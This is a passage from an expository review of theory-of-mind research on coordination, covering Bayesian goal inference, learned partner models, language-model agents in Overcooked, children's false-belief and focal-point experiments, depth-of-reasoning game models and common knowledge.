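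Wu et al. also asked 60 people to watch six short scenes and judge who was doing what. In one, an agent puts a tomato on the counter. It may be leaving the tomato for the other agent to plate, or freeing its own hands for the lettuce. After a few more moves, people thought the first explanation was more likely, and its probability in the model rose too. Bayesian delegation matched the average judgements better than the other four agents, though Wu et al. had chosen *β* to fit these same judgements.

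An agent that acts on the most probable allocation ignores how much more probable it is than the alternatives. In Ana's place, it would go for the plate after Ben's first step, when wiping the counter is still the better choice. The agents also cannot tell when they have finished their own part of a shared sub-task, so an agent that has passed the lettuce across the counter doesn't move on to its next job.

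### Learning to predict agents

Researchers built the assumption of rational planning into both of these models. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a neural network that instead learns to predict other agents from examples. It has three parts. The character net summarises what an agent did in past episodes as a list of numbers, and the mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. The prediction net combines both summaries with the current scene to predict what the agent will do next, which object it will take, and where it will go.

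ToMnet trains on many agents and is then tested on new ones from the same population. It uses what it has learned about agents in general as a prior, which it updates with the summary of a new agent's behaviour. In one experiment, most agents had a favourite among four objects, but some were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest one. After a single episode in which an agent made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby one next time.

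Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent that sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it must reach a star before going to its favourite object, which it passes on the way. When it reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent then heads back to where its favourite object was, unless it saw the swap. ToMnet, which received the whole grid as input, correctly predicted that agents would react much more to nearby swaps than to distant ones. But it did not learn a sharp limit to what agents could see, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. The pattern was the same when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps.

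Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet implicitly understands that agents act on their own beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. Povinelli's objection to the ape studies applies too, since a network trained to predict behaviour could have learned only that agents respond to what is near them. A later version did predict the agents' beliefs, but it learned this from belief reports that the researchers had trained the agents to produce, and such reports are not available for strangers.

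ToMnet also observes without acting, so it tested only prediction. More recent systems use a learned partner model to choose actions. The network in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) estimates how likely the partner is to have each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion. *ToM2Vec* (2026) gives a language-model agent a learned numerical summary of its partner. In Overcooked, this raised the agent's score by an average of 17.3 points with GPT-5.4 as its partner, although it had trained only with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. This is some evidence that what such a system learns about one partner can carry over to a quite different one.

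### Language models with explicit inference

Language models can plan kitchen tasks without these inference methods, but a good planner may still predict its partner badly. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) found that the strongest planner ranked near the bottom at predicting its partner. DeepSeek mentioned the other agent in almost every planning step, yet its predictions were among the least accurate.

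Several groups therefore use a language model to supply the terms in Bayes' rule. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) takes the likelihood of each action from a language model's probabilities. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together, and only the person knows what it should look like from her side. For each design she might have in mind, a language model lists the actions she would plausibly take, then compares them with what she did.

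*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of hypotheses. It starts with the latest moment in a story and a simple model of the person's mind. It adds another mental state, such as what the person saw, only if this makes the answer more certain by more than a fixed amount. If the answer is still too uncertain, it considers earlier moments in the story. Zhang and colleagues report the best results to date on several theory-of-mind benchmarks, but these only test whether the system answers questions correctly.

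In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) tested whether better use of a partner model leads to better teamwork. In their system, BayesBeliefAgent, a language model chooses among skills such as chopping or washing, each of which takes several steps. A separate Bayesian module estimates which skill the partner is using. It bases the likelihoods on what the agent itself would do if it were using that skill, a simple form of simulation theory. If the partner does something unlikely under a confident and stable estimate, the agent stops what it is doing and the language model chooses again.

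Goel and colleagues paired the agent with 12 unfamiliar partners in three kitchen layouts and compared it with ProAgent, another language-model planner. The table shows results with GPT-4o, averaged over three groups of partners:

| Layout and agent | Partner's skill identified | Unsuitable skill despite a correct estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open, BayesBeliefAgent** | 79% | 20% | 1,097 |
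| **Open, ProAgent** | 78% | 41% | 556 |
| **Ring, BayesBeliefAgent** | 71% | 28% | 467 |
| **Ring, ProAgent** | 71% | 38% | 248 |
| **Forced Coordination, BayesBeliefAgent** | 61% | 42% | 14 |
| **Forced Coordination, ProAgent** | 60% | 47% | 3 |

The two systems predicted their partners about equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent was better at acting on its predictions. With one group of partners in the Open layout, it earned 1,533 points. It earned 1,405 when its estimate of the partner could only interrupt the agent, 1,190 when the estimate only appeared in the language model's prompt, and 1,080 with neither. Even 1,080 is far above ProAgent's 732, so part of the advantage does not come from partner inference. Rewards varied by more than 400 points from run to run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

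Replanning every ten steps, without waiting for a surprise, earned almost as much in that setting (1,490) but took 43 replans per episode instead of two. The Bayesian module therefore mainly avoids unnecessary replanning. TALENTS, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 1,064 on Ring, more than twice as much as BayesBeliefAgent, but did somewhat worse on Open. Goel and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the language model's planning.

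### Where the inference breaks

Ana's conclusions about Ben are only as good as the 0.8 and 0.3 she started with. Suppose Ben always walks to the plates by way of the onions, out of habit. A step towards the onions is then just as likely whichever he wants, and Ana should stay at 0.5. But she reaches 0.88 after two steps and over 0.99 after five, so watching him for longer makes her more confident in a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Setting *β* lower allows for random slips but not for a consistent habit, and it makes her slower to infer the goals of partners who do act sensibly. With 0.6 and 0.4, she would be at 0.69 after two steps and still wiping the counter.

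The food-truck study avoided this problem by leaving out five of its 78 scenes, in which the student acted as no rational student would. Baker and colleagues suggest that people make Ana's mistake of expecting others to be rational even in situations where people plan badly. A learned model like ToMnet could learn Ben's habit from enough past episodes involving him or people like him.

The number of hypotheses is another problem. Three agents and five sub-tasks give 125 allocations, and the observer has to work out what a sensible agent would do under each. Adding possible beliefs multiplies that number. A language model can shorten the list by generating only plausible hypotheses, but the observer can't use Bayes' rule to infer a goal that isn't on the list. If Ben is going for the salt next to the onions, and Ana has only considered onions and plates, she will become confident that he wants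 an onion. BayesBeliefAgent has this weakness because its designers wrote its list of skills by hand.

Even when the partner is rational and the list of possible goals is complete, an action may fit several goals equally well. If the onions and plates are on the same shelf, Ana's probability for each goal stays at 0.5 as Ben walks towards the shelf, until he reaches out his hand. She could look for other evidence, such as something he has said. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) combines a person's actions with her ambiguous instructions, then chooses the help with the lowest expected cost across all her possible goals.

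Ana could also ask Ben. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that asks a question only when the expected information is worth the interruption. If Ana knows the answer, she is sure to save 10 seconds. When her belief is at 0.5, the best she can do without asking is to save 5 seconds by wiping the counter, so a question is worth up to 5 seconds of Ben's time. At 0.88, it is worth only 2.5 seconds.

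All these calculations assume that Ben has already decided what to fetch. If he is watching Ana to see which item she leaves for him, his steps depend on what he expects her to do, and she can no longer infer his goal from his steps in the same way.

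## Reasoning about what the partner expects of you

Ana therefore has to reason about what Ben expects of her. In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published the story that psychologists first used to test whether children can follow this kind of nested reasoning.

John and Mary are in a park where a man sells ice cream from a van. Mary goes home to get money. While she is away, the ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to the church. He then meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't know this. The experimenter asks where John thinks Mary will go to buy her ice cream.

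The right answer is the park. Both John and Mary know where the van is, so the only false belief in the story is John's belief about what Mary believes. A child who thinks only about the van will say the church, and so will a child who works out what Mary believes but forgets to consider what John knows about her belief.

*Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) used stories with a third location to tell these two mistakes apart. Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. Their mother later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both are out. When the experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look, the right answer is the drawer. A child who says the TV stand is reporting where the chocolate is, and one who says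 the toy box is reporting where Murat will really look. Only 17% of answers from 72 children aged five and six were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% were about Murat's own belief and 29% about the chocolate's real location. Most of these children could evidently think about one mind but did not go on to consider the second. The finding is not settled, because preliminary results from another group of children this age had shown mostly answers about the real location.

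Children usually pass the ice-cream story at six or seven. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (1994), in *A Second Look at Second-Order Belief Attribution in Autism*, argue that they pass it this late because the story is long and complex, and that children who understand a simple false belief need no new concept. They used a shorter story, in which a mother hides a birthday puppy in the basement and tells her son Peter that she has bought him a toy. Peter finds the puppy without her knowing. His grandmother then phones and asks the mother what Peter thinks he is getting. In an earlier study with this kind of story, almost half the preschoolers correctly said that the mother would answer "a toy" and could explain why. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan gave two such stories to 12 autistic participants who had already passed an ordinary false-belief test, and 7 got both right, compared with 8 of 12 participants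 with intellectual disabilities. In a 1989 study by Baron-Cohen, none of ten autistic participants who had passed the ordinary test passed the ice-cream story.

But the puppy story may also be easier because it requires less nested reasoning. A child can answer "a toy" by repeating what the mother told Peter. When Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan asked for explanations, nobody in either group mentioned what the mother thought Peter knew, and the most common answer was that she wanted to surprise him.

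The choice of story still makes a large difference to children's scores. In *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) gave 59 Italian children aged five to seven the ice-cream story and a simpler one about a chocolate bar. The 23 older children earned 46% of the available marks on the chocolate story but only 2% on the ice-cream story. The marking was strict, since children had to explain their answers to get full marks and scored nothing if they failed the easier questions.

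### Four boxes and a wrong label

These stories test whether a child can describe a nested belief. Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015), in *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, asked whether children can also use one to coordinate. They tested 52 pairs of six-year-olds in Leipzig with four boxes of gummy bears. A box released its gummy bears only after receiving two balls, and each child had one ball, so both had to choose the same box.

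In the first practice rounds, the children chose one after the other, and the first told the second which box to use. Then the experimenter forbade talking and put four sweets in one box and two in each of the others. Pictures on the boxes showed how many sweets each contained. Most pairs settled on the box with four without help. Once they had done this twice, the test began.

After the second child left the room, the experimenter told the first child that he had mixed up the pictures, and that the four gummy bears were really in a box marked with two. The first child now knew where the best prize was, but had good reason to think that her partner didn't. To match her partner, she had to choose the box marked with four and settle for two gummy bears.

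Outside, the second child was watching on a monitor. The sound was off, but another experimenter explained the mistake and pointed out that the first child didn't know anyone was watching. He switched off the monitor before the first child chose. Both children knew where the four gummy bears were, and both would have liked to meet there. But the second child had to realise that her partner would not expect her to know, and that he or she would therefore go to the wrongly marked box.

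In a control condition, each child received two balls and could open any box alone. The table shows how many chose the wrongly marked box:

| | Had to match a partner | Could choose alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First child** | 55.7% | 7.7% |
| **Second child** | 46.2% | 19.2% |

Both differences are statistically significant, though the difference for second children is only just so (*p* = 0.039). The control shows that the children had not forgotten where the prize was or failed to resist the picture of four sweets. Their explanations also fit their choices. Of the 13 first children who chose the marked box and gave a reason, 9 mentioned their partner, while most of those who avoided it talked about the sweets.

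The evidence for second-order reasoning is weaker than for first-order reasoning. Only 5 of the 11 second children who chose the marked box mentioned their partner. The experimenter had also told the second children that the first child would probably choose the box she expected them to choose, so they only had to work out which box that was. During practice, each pair had also succeeded twice by going to the box marked with a picture. A child could have made the same choices without thinking about anyone's beliefs if she treated going to that box as a convention for playing together and dropped it when she could play alone.

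About half the second children went elsewhere, but they may still have reasoned correctly. Suppose a second child puts the chance that her partner chose the marked box at *q*, and thinks her partner otherwise went to the box with four. The marked box gives the pair 2*q* gummy bears on average and the other gives 4(1 − *q*), so the marked box is better only when *q* exceeds 2/3. Only 55.7% of first children chose it. If all the others went for the four, a second child would have averaged 1.1 gummy bears at the marked box and 1.8 at the other. A child who understood her partner's false belief but doubted that her partner would act sensibly on it might reasonably have gambled on the box with four. Grueneisen and colleagues also suggest that some children were gambling, but attribute this to a liking for risk at this age.

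Children do much worse at nested reasoning in competitive games. In a 1968 study by Flavell and colleagues, a child emptied one of two cups, hoping her opponent would pick it. If she expects him to go for cup A, she should empty A. If she thinks he will anticipate that, she should empty B, and if she thinks he will anticipate that too, she should empty A again. Hardly any children under ten reasoned as far as the last step. But a child who empties A may have thought two steps ahead or not at all, so the experimenters had to rely on children's explanations, and young children may have thought more deeply than they could explain.

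### Agents of different depths

In game theory and computer science, researchers describe this kind of reasoning with agents of depth 0, 1, 2 and so on, where an agent of depth *k* uses *k*th-order theory of mind. An agent of depth 0 chooses without considering what its partner thinks. For any greater depth, the definition refers to the depth below:

*a*(*k*) = best response to *a*(*k* − 1)

Here *a*(*k*) is the action of an agent of depth *k*. An agent of depth 1 works out what a depth-0 partner would do and chooses the best response. An agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1, so it works out what it would itself do at depth 0, how its partner would respond, and then its own best response. Every agent above depth 0 believes it thinks exactly one step further than its partner.

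*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) changed this last assumption. In its model, people who think zero steps choose at random. People who think *k* steps expect to meet a mix of people who think fewer steps, and they know the relative proportions of each group. But they are overconfident, because they ignore the possibility that others think as far as they do.

A number-guessing game shows how the two models differ. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A one-step thinker expects the others to choose at random, which would average 50, and so picks about 33. In the simpler model, a two-step thinker expects everyone else to pick 33 and so picks 22. In Camerer and colleagues' model, she allows for some random players. If people think 1.5 steps on average, she expects 40% random players and 60% one-step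 thinkers. Their average would be 40, so she picks about 27. If everyone reasoned without limit and knew that the others did too, they would all pick 0.

Camerer and colleagues estimated how many steps of thinking would best explain the average number that various groups picked:

| Group | Average number picked | Estimated average steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Chief executives** | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| **80-year-olds** | 37.0 | 1.1 |
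| **US high-school students** | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| **Economics PhDs** | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| **Portfolio managers** | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| **Game theorists** | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Across nearly 100 games of different kinds, an average of one to two steps of reasoning fitted most results. These estimates come from people's choices, and people may be able to reason further than their choices show. A game theorist who could follow the argument down to 0 would still lose by picking 0 in a room full of high-school students. She does best by reasoning one step further than they do, so her choice would suggest a depth of only two or three steps.

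### Depth in the stag hunt

Game theorists call Ana and Ben's choice between a joint hunt and hunting alone a stag hunt. If they play it once, without contact, deeper reasoning does not help in the model of Camerer and colleagues. A one-step thinker expects her partner to choose either option with equal probability. Joining would then give her 4 half the time, or 2 on average, so she hunts alone for a certain 3. A two-step thinker expects a mixture of people who choose at random and people who hunt alone, so she hunts alone too, as does everyone who thinks further. If hunting alone gave only 1, all of these thinkers would join.

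The model explains why larger groups find it harder to cooperate. Suppose hunting alone pays 1.5, while a joint hunt pays each hunter 4 if everyone turns up and nothing otherwise. A one-step thinker assumes that each partner decides by tossing a coin. With one partner, joining is worth 2 on average, so she joins. With two, the chance that both turn up is a quarter, so joining is worth only 1 and she hunts alone. Experiments with real groups show the same tendency.

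Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, found that depth of reasoning can matter when the hunters move around and can see each other. In their model, a one-step hunter assumes that her partner wanders aimlessly, so she goes for the nearest rabbit, which she can catch alone, unless her partner is already near the stag. A two-step hunter knows that her partner wants the stag too and may come if she approaches it, so she sets off for it from further away. With each extra step of reasoning, the hunters go for the stag from more positions, until they pursue it almost wherever they start. The model in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, whose hunters weigh risks more as people do, shows the same pattern.

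Hunters in the 2008 model can also infer how many steps of reasoning their partner uses. As in inverse planning, they compare its moves with those expected for each number of steps, and then reason one step further than it does. Yoshida and colleagues tested this on six adults, who each played forty rounds in a maze with computer partners. A player who caught a rabbit earned 10 points, while trapping a stag earned each player 20 but required both of them. One computer partner reasoned one step ahead and mostly chased rabbits, while the other reasoned five steps ahead and chased the stag.

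A model in which players adjusted to their partner's depth of reasoning explained the adults' moves better than one in which their depth was fixed. The best version assumed that players could allow for a partner who thinks five steps ahead, and so think six steps ahead themselves. Six is far more than 1.5, but the two figures are hard to compare. The adults played many rounds against the same two partners. No partner thought more than five steps ahead, so the experiment could not have detected much greater depth. In a simpler version of the hunt, hunters who think four or more steps ahead value positions almost identically, so their moves are hard to tell apart.

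The result mainly shows that people adapted to their partners. Someone who noticed that one partner usually goes for the stag, and simply joined it, would adapt too. Yoshida and colleagues point out that agents who don't reason about their partner can behave exactly the same way if they care enough about their partner's reward.

### When equal depths fail

Nested reasoning can also make coordination worse. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose A or B at the same time, perhaps the onion or the plate, and each earns 5 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose also that a depth-0 agent picks A, perhaps because it is nearer.

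Depth 1 expects A and so picks B. Depth 2 expects B and so picks A. Depth 3 picks B again, and so on, with every even depth choosing A and every odd depth choosing B. The table gives the points each player earns:

| | Ben has depth 0 (picks A) | Ben has depth 1 (picks B) | Ben has depth 2 (picks A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana has depth 0 (picks A)** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Ana has depth 1 (picks B)** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
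| **Ana has depth 2 (picks A)** | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Players whose depths differ by one succeed, because the deeper reasoner correctly assumes that the other reasons exactly one step less. Players with equal depths always fail. If both have depth 1, for example, each expects the other to take A, so both take B. They would do better by tossing coins, because their choices would then differ half the time.

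Now suppose they earn 5 only if they choose the same option. A depth-0 player still picks A, and players at every greater depth expect A and pick it to match. All nine combinations in the table succeed, so neither player needs to know how deeply the other thinks. Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that once players of some depth choose a strategy that is the best response to itself, everyone who thinks further chooses it too.

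The matching game is this easy only because both players start from the same idea of what a depth-0 player would do. If Ana assumes that the obvious choice is A and Ben assumes that it is B, further reasoning leads each of them back to their own starting point. They need a focal point, an option that stands out to both.

In larger groups, differences in depth of reasoning can help people choose different options. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which a dozen or so players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is enough room and nothing if there isn't, while those who stay out earn 0.5. The number who enter is remarkably close to the number of places, even on the first attempt and without communication. In their model, this happens because the deeper thinkers enter when they expect too few of the others to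 do so and stay out when they expect too many, which corrects most of the shallower thinkers' mistakes. If everyone reasoned to the same depth, they would all enter or all stay out.

### Language-model agents of fixed depth

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play the game with different choices for 15 rounds. They built each agent from Llama 3.3 70B and gave it a fixed depth of 0, 1 or 2. A depth-2 agent, for example, first predicts what a depth-1 partner would do and then chooses a response. In one version of the game, each agent sees only its partner's choice from the previous round. Mu and colleagues started every pair with a failure, so that no pair could succeed by luck in the first round and then repeat its choices.

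Suppose both agents have just chosen A. An agent of depth 0 responds to its partner's last choice by switching to B. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays with A. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Two agents of equal depth therefore make the same choice every time and keep failing to coordinate. Mu and colleagues call a pair aligned if the agents' depths differ by one.

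They also tested the agents in two grid mazes, where each must reach its own goal without blocking the other, and in a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The table gives the range of average results over all aligned or misaligned pairs:

| Task | Aligned pairs | Misaligned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice game, last choice visible (points out of 75)** | 75 | 0 |
| **Choice game, running totals visible (points out of 75)** | 75 | 0–22 |
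| **Wider maze (steps, limit 30)** | 6 | 23–30 |
| **Narrower maze (steps, limit 30)** | 7–8 | 30 |
| **Overcooked (steps, limit 100)** | 44–51 | 84–100 |

The misaligned agents would have scored higher in the choice game by tossing a coin, which earns 37.5 points on average, than they did by reasoning. When the agents could see running totals of each other's choices, misaligned pairs occasionally stopped switching together. This happened once both options had come up about equally often, because the language model then sometimes chose differently for the two agents.

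The perfect scores of 75 and 0 follow almost directly from the rules of the game and the way Mu and colleagues built the agents. The mazes and the kitchen are better evidence, because the agents had to plan many moves and the effect was still large. Mu and colleagues' conclusion that only aligned reasoning leads to effective collaboration is too general, because all their tasks require the agents to do different things, such as one waiting while the other passes. In a task that required the agents to do the same thing, aligned and misaligned pairs should do equally well.

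### Estimating the partner's depth

An agent that doesn't know its partner's depth can try to learn it. The adaptive agent that Mu and colleagues designed keeps three imaginary partners, of depths 0, 1 and 2, and repeats four steps:

1. Each imaginary partner predicts what the real partner will do next.
2. The agent picks one of these predictions, based on how accurate each imaginary partner has been so far.
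3. It chooses the best response to that prediction.
4. It sees what the real partner did and updates the three records.

Mu and colleagues tried two rules for the second step. Under "follow the leader", the agent always uses the imaginary partner with the fewest mistakes. Under "Hedge", each imaginary partner starts with a weight of 1, and every mistake multiplies its weight by about 0.37. The agent then picks a partner at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If only the depth-1 partner was wrong in the first round, its probability falls from 33% to 16%, and the other two rise to 42% each.

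In Overcooked, for example, the adaptive agent can't tell its partner's depth during the first four steps, because the two agents don't get in each other's way. At the fifth step, both want to approach the pot. A partner of depth 0 walks straight into the adaptive agent's path, while a partner of depth 1 expects the adaptive agent to move and waits. After seeing what its partner does, the adaptive agent gives way if the partner has depth 0 and goes first if it has depth 1.

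In the choice game, follow the leader scored 75 points with partners of fixed depth 0 or 2, and 70 with partners of fixed depth 1. Follow the leader apparently starts by assuming depth 0 and loses one round before correcting itself. Hedge averaged between 70 and 73 because it occasionally picks a less accurate prediction.

However, follow the leader scored 0 against a copy of itself. Both agents first assume the other has depth 0 and will switch, so both stay. Each then concludes the other has depth 1 and will stay again, so both switch. By then, each of the three imaginary partners has made one mistake, and the cycle starts again. Each agent assumes its partner has a fixed depth, but the partner is changing at the same time and in the same way. Hedge's random choices break this symmetry, and two copies of Hedge averaged 68 points when they could see each other's last choice.

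In the two-option game, the adaptive agent may not need theory of mind. Depths 0 and 2 always make the same choice, so the agent only has to learn whether its partner tends to switch or stay after a failure, which a behaviour-reader could learn by counting. The imaginary partners should be more useful in a game like Overcooked, where the agent can use them to predict what a partner will do in new situations.

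Mu and colleagues also paired various agents in Overcooked, including a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, neither of which uses a language model. Averaged over its partners, the adaptive agent took 48 steps with follow the leader and 49 with Hedge, compared with 56 to 65 for agents of fixed depth. The agent trained by reinforcement learning also averaged 49. Adapting to the partner's depth was therefore better than assuming the wrong depth, but it had no clear advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

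Depth matters less when more combinations of choices succeed. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game, so that whatever the partner chose, two of the three options worked. They also made the language model's choices more random. Misaligned pairs then averaged between 35 and 66 points, and aligned pairs between 47 and 74. Because they made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each contributed. Two agents choosing at random would average 50 points. One aligned pair, of depths 1 and 2, earned less than that, 46.5 points, when each agent could see the other's last choice.

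## Choosing the same option without talking

Suppose Ana and Ben lose each other in a market with two gates, and neither has a phone. They want to meet but don't care at which gate. Ana should go where she expects Ben to go, but Ben is trying to go where he expects her to go. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either gate, she has an even chance of meeting him whichever she picks. Thinking about what he expects her to do doesn't improve her odds, however many steps she adds, because he has no more reason to expect her at one gate than at the other.

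Random guesses are less likely to match when there are more options. If two people win a prize for naming the same whole number from 1 to 100, guessing at random gives them a 1% chance of winning. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often settle on 1, 50 or 100 instead.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained this success in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People look for a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them, and it doesn't matter why it stands out. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes his line that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key".

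Schelling informally tested whether people he knew could make the same choice without talking. When they had to match a partner's call of heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a time or place, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many of them lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central. People from elsewhere might well have chosen another place.

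Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a controlled version with two groups of about 90 people each. One group answered questions however they liked. The other earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner.

| Question | Most common answer, free choice | Most common answer, matching a partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads or tails** | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |
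| **A flower** | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| **A colour** | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| **A positive number** | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |

Roses and heads could be popular in the second group just because they come to mind first. The limited-depth model from the stag hunt can explain this if depth-0 players name whatever occurs to them, but it explains the number question less well. Someone who correctly predicted the free choices would have said 7, while the people who wanted to match mostly said 1. They seem to have looked for a rule that picks out a single answer, such as "take the first one".

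They might also have been bad at predicting what others would say. Bardsley and colleagues tested this in Amsterdam and Nottingham in 2010 by asking people to pick any answer, guess what a partner had picked, or coordinate with a partner. Aharon and colleagues later had a language model sort the answers by what made them stand out. In Amsterdam, people favoured options at an extreme when picking or guessing. When coordinating, they favoured a different kind of option and matched more often. So coordinating involved more than guessing what the other person would pick.

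Children can choose the same option without talking by the age of five. In *Children use salience to solve coordination problems*, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) gave 72 pairs of children four boxes, three with the same picture and one with a different picture. Partners had to choose the same box. They chose the odd box more often than children in a control condition, who could open a box alone. Five- and eight-year-olds chose it more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not.

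A child might choose the odd box without considering whether her partner will notice it too. Goldvicht-Bacon and Diesendruck tested for this in *Children's capacity to use cultural focal points in coordination problems* by varying the partner. Five-year-olds had to hide a sticker in the box where another child was most likely to search. One box carried a symbol that only people from their own culture were likely to know. The children used this box more often when the other child shared their culture, and less often when they were competing with such a child. The symbol was always equally familiar to them, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference. They may have thought about what the other child knew, or just learned that children like themselves choose certain symbols.

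### Common knowledge

A focal point has to stand out to both people, and each has to be confident that it stands out to the other. Suppose Ana and Ben have both noticed a clock over the north gate. If Ana thinks Ben missed it, the clock gives her no reason to go there.

The two have common knowledge of the clock when both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else has. Once one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, even though the students have learned only about one another and nothing new about the instructor.

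Common knowledge is hard to build from private messages. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, recount the classic case of two generals who will win if they attack together, but either will be routed if he attacks alone. The first sends a message but doesn't know whether it arrived. The second can confirm it, but then he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and however many more messages they exchange, the sender of the last one is still unsure.

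People can coordinate without common knowledge, although De Freitas and colleagues conclude that they need it. Suppose Ana sends Ben a note saying that she is going to the valley to hunt, and notes get through 95% of the time. If Ben will come whenever he gets one, going to the valley gives her 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 on average, which is more than the 3 she gets near home. If the note arrives, Ben knows she is going and should go too. They will hunt together 95% of the time, although Ana never finds out beforehand whether he got the note. A 95% chance may not be enough when more is at stake. If being alone in the valley gave her −100 instead of 0, going would give her 3.8 − 5 = −1.2 on average, and she should stay near home.

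### The butcher and the baker

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested how much each level of knowledge matters. Participants played a butcher or a baker who could make a small, certain profit alone or try for a larger one together, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together paid more only on days when conditions were good. The experimenters varied how the players heard that they were. The table describes the baker's side, with the approximate figures that Thomas gave in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015):

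| What the baker knows | Tried to work together |
|---|---|
| **Conditions are good** | 15% |
| **The butcher knows this too** | 50% |
| **The butcher also knows that she knows** | 50% |
| **Everyone heard it from a loudspeaker** | 85% |

*Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives slightly different figures (about 10%, just under half and about 90%) but shows the same pattern. *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve Coordination Problems* (Deutchman and McAuliffe, 2023) extended the finding to American children aged six to nine.

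The results in the middle rows are odd. A baker in the second row knows that the butcher has heard the news, but also that he doesn't know whether she has heard it. He is therefore in the same position as the people in the first row, only about 15% of whom tried to work together. If she expects him to act as they did, she should nearly always work alone, yet about half the people in her position tried to work together. Apparently they were reassured that their partner knew, but didn't think through what that partner would do.

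The experiment also doesn't show why the loudspeaker worked so well. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon, presumably without thinking about what other corals know. A public announcement might likewise prompt people to cooperate without thinking about other people's minds.

They therefore asked people directly what two characters, Edward and Sally, would know about each other's knowledge. In one story, they are standing in their shared garden when a car crashes in front of them. In another, Sally doesn't see the crash, but her roommate tells her about it and says that Edward saw it. Edward doesn't know that she has heard. The 60 participants rated how certain they were that Edward held each of several beliefs. In the first story, where the crash was public, they were 88% certain that he knew about it, 76% certain that he believed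 "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash", and still 73% certain of a belief with six layers.

Then they read a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow, and chose which of three commentators they agreed with. When the event was public, 63% agreed with the one who thought the sentence was true no matter how many layers it had, compared with 23% when only one character knew about the other. In a second study, 57 people saw cartoons of a coffee spill in a library. The figures were 90% when the spill was public and 18% when each guard had seen it privately.

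So people seem to notice that an event was public and assume the nested beliefs follow, rather than working through each layer. This shortcut causes errors when an event was not public. In the second study, participants were 30% to 36% certain of nested beliefs that the characters had no grounds to hold. Two of the researchers made the same mistake when designing the study, by crediting a character with one layer too many, and the third caught it.

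### What would we agree on?

In 2014 Jennifer Misyak and colleagues proposed a different way to choose, called virtual bargaining. Each person asks what the two of them would agree on if they could talk, and then does their part, instead of predicting what their partner will do. In the stag hunt, Ana and Ben would obviously agree to hunt together, so each sets off for the valley, whereas a one-step thinker would have stayed near home.

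*How could we make a social robot?* describes a game that Misyak and colleagues used to study this. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them many. The sender knows what is in each box but can only place a single token on one of them. The receiver then decides what to open. The players have not agreed what the token means.

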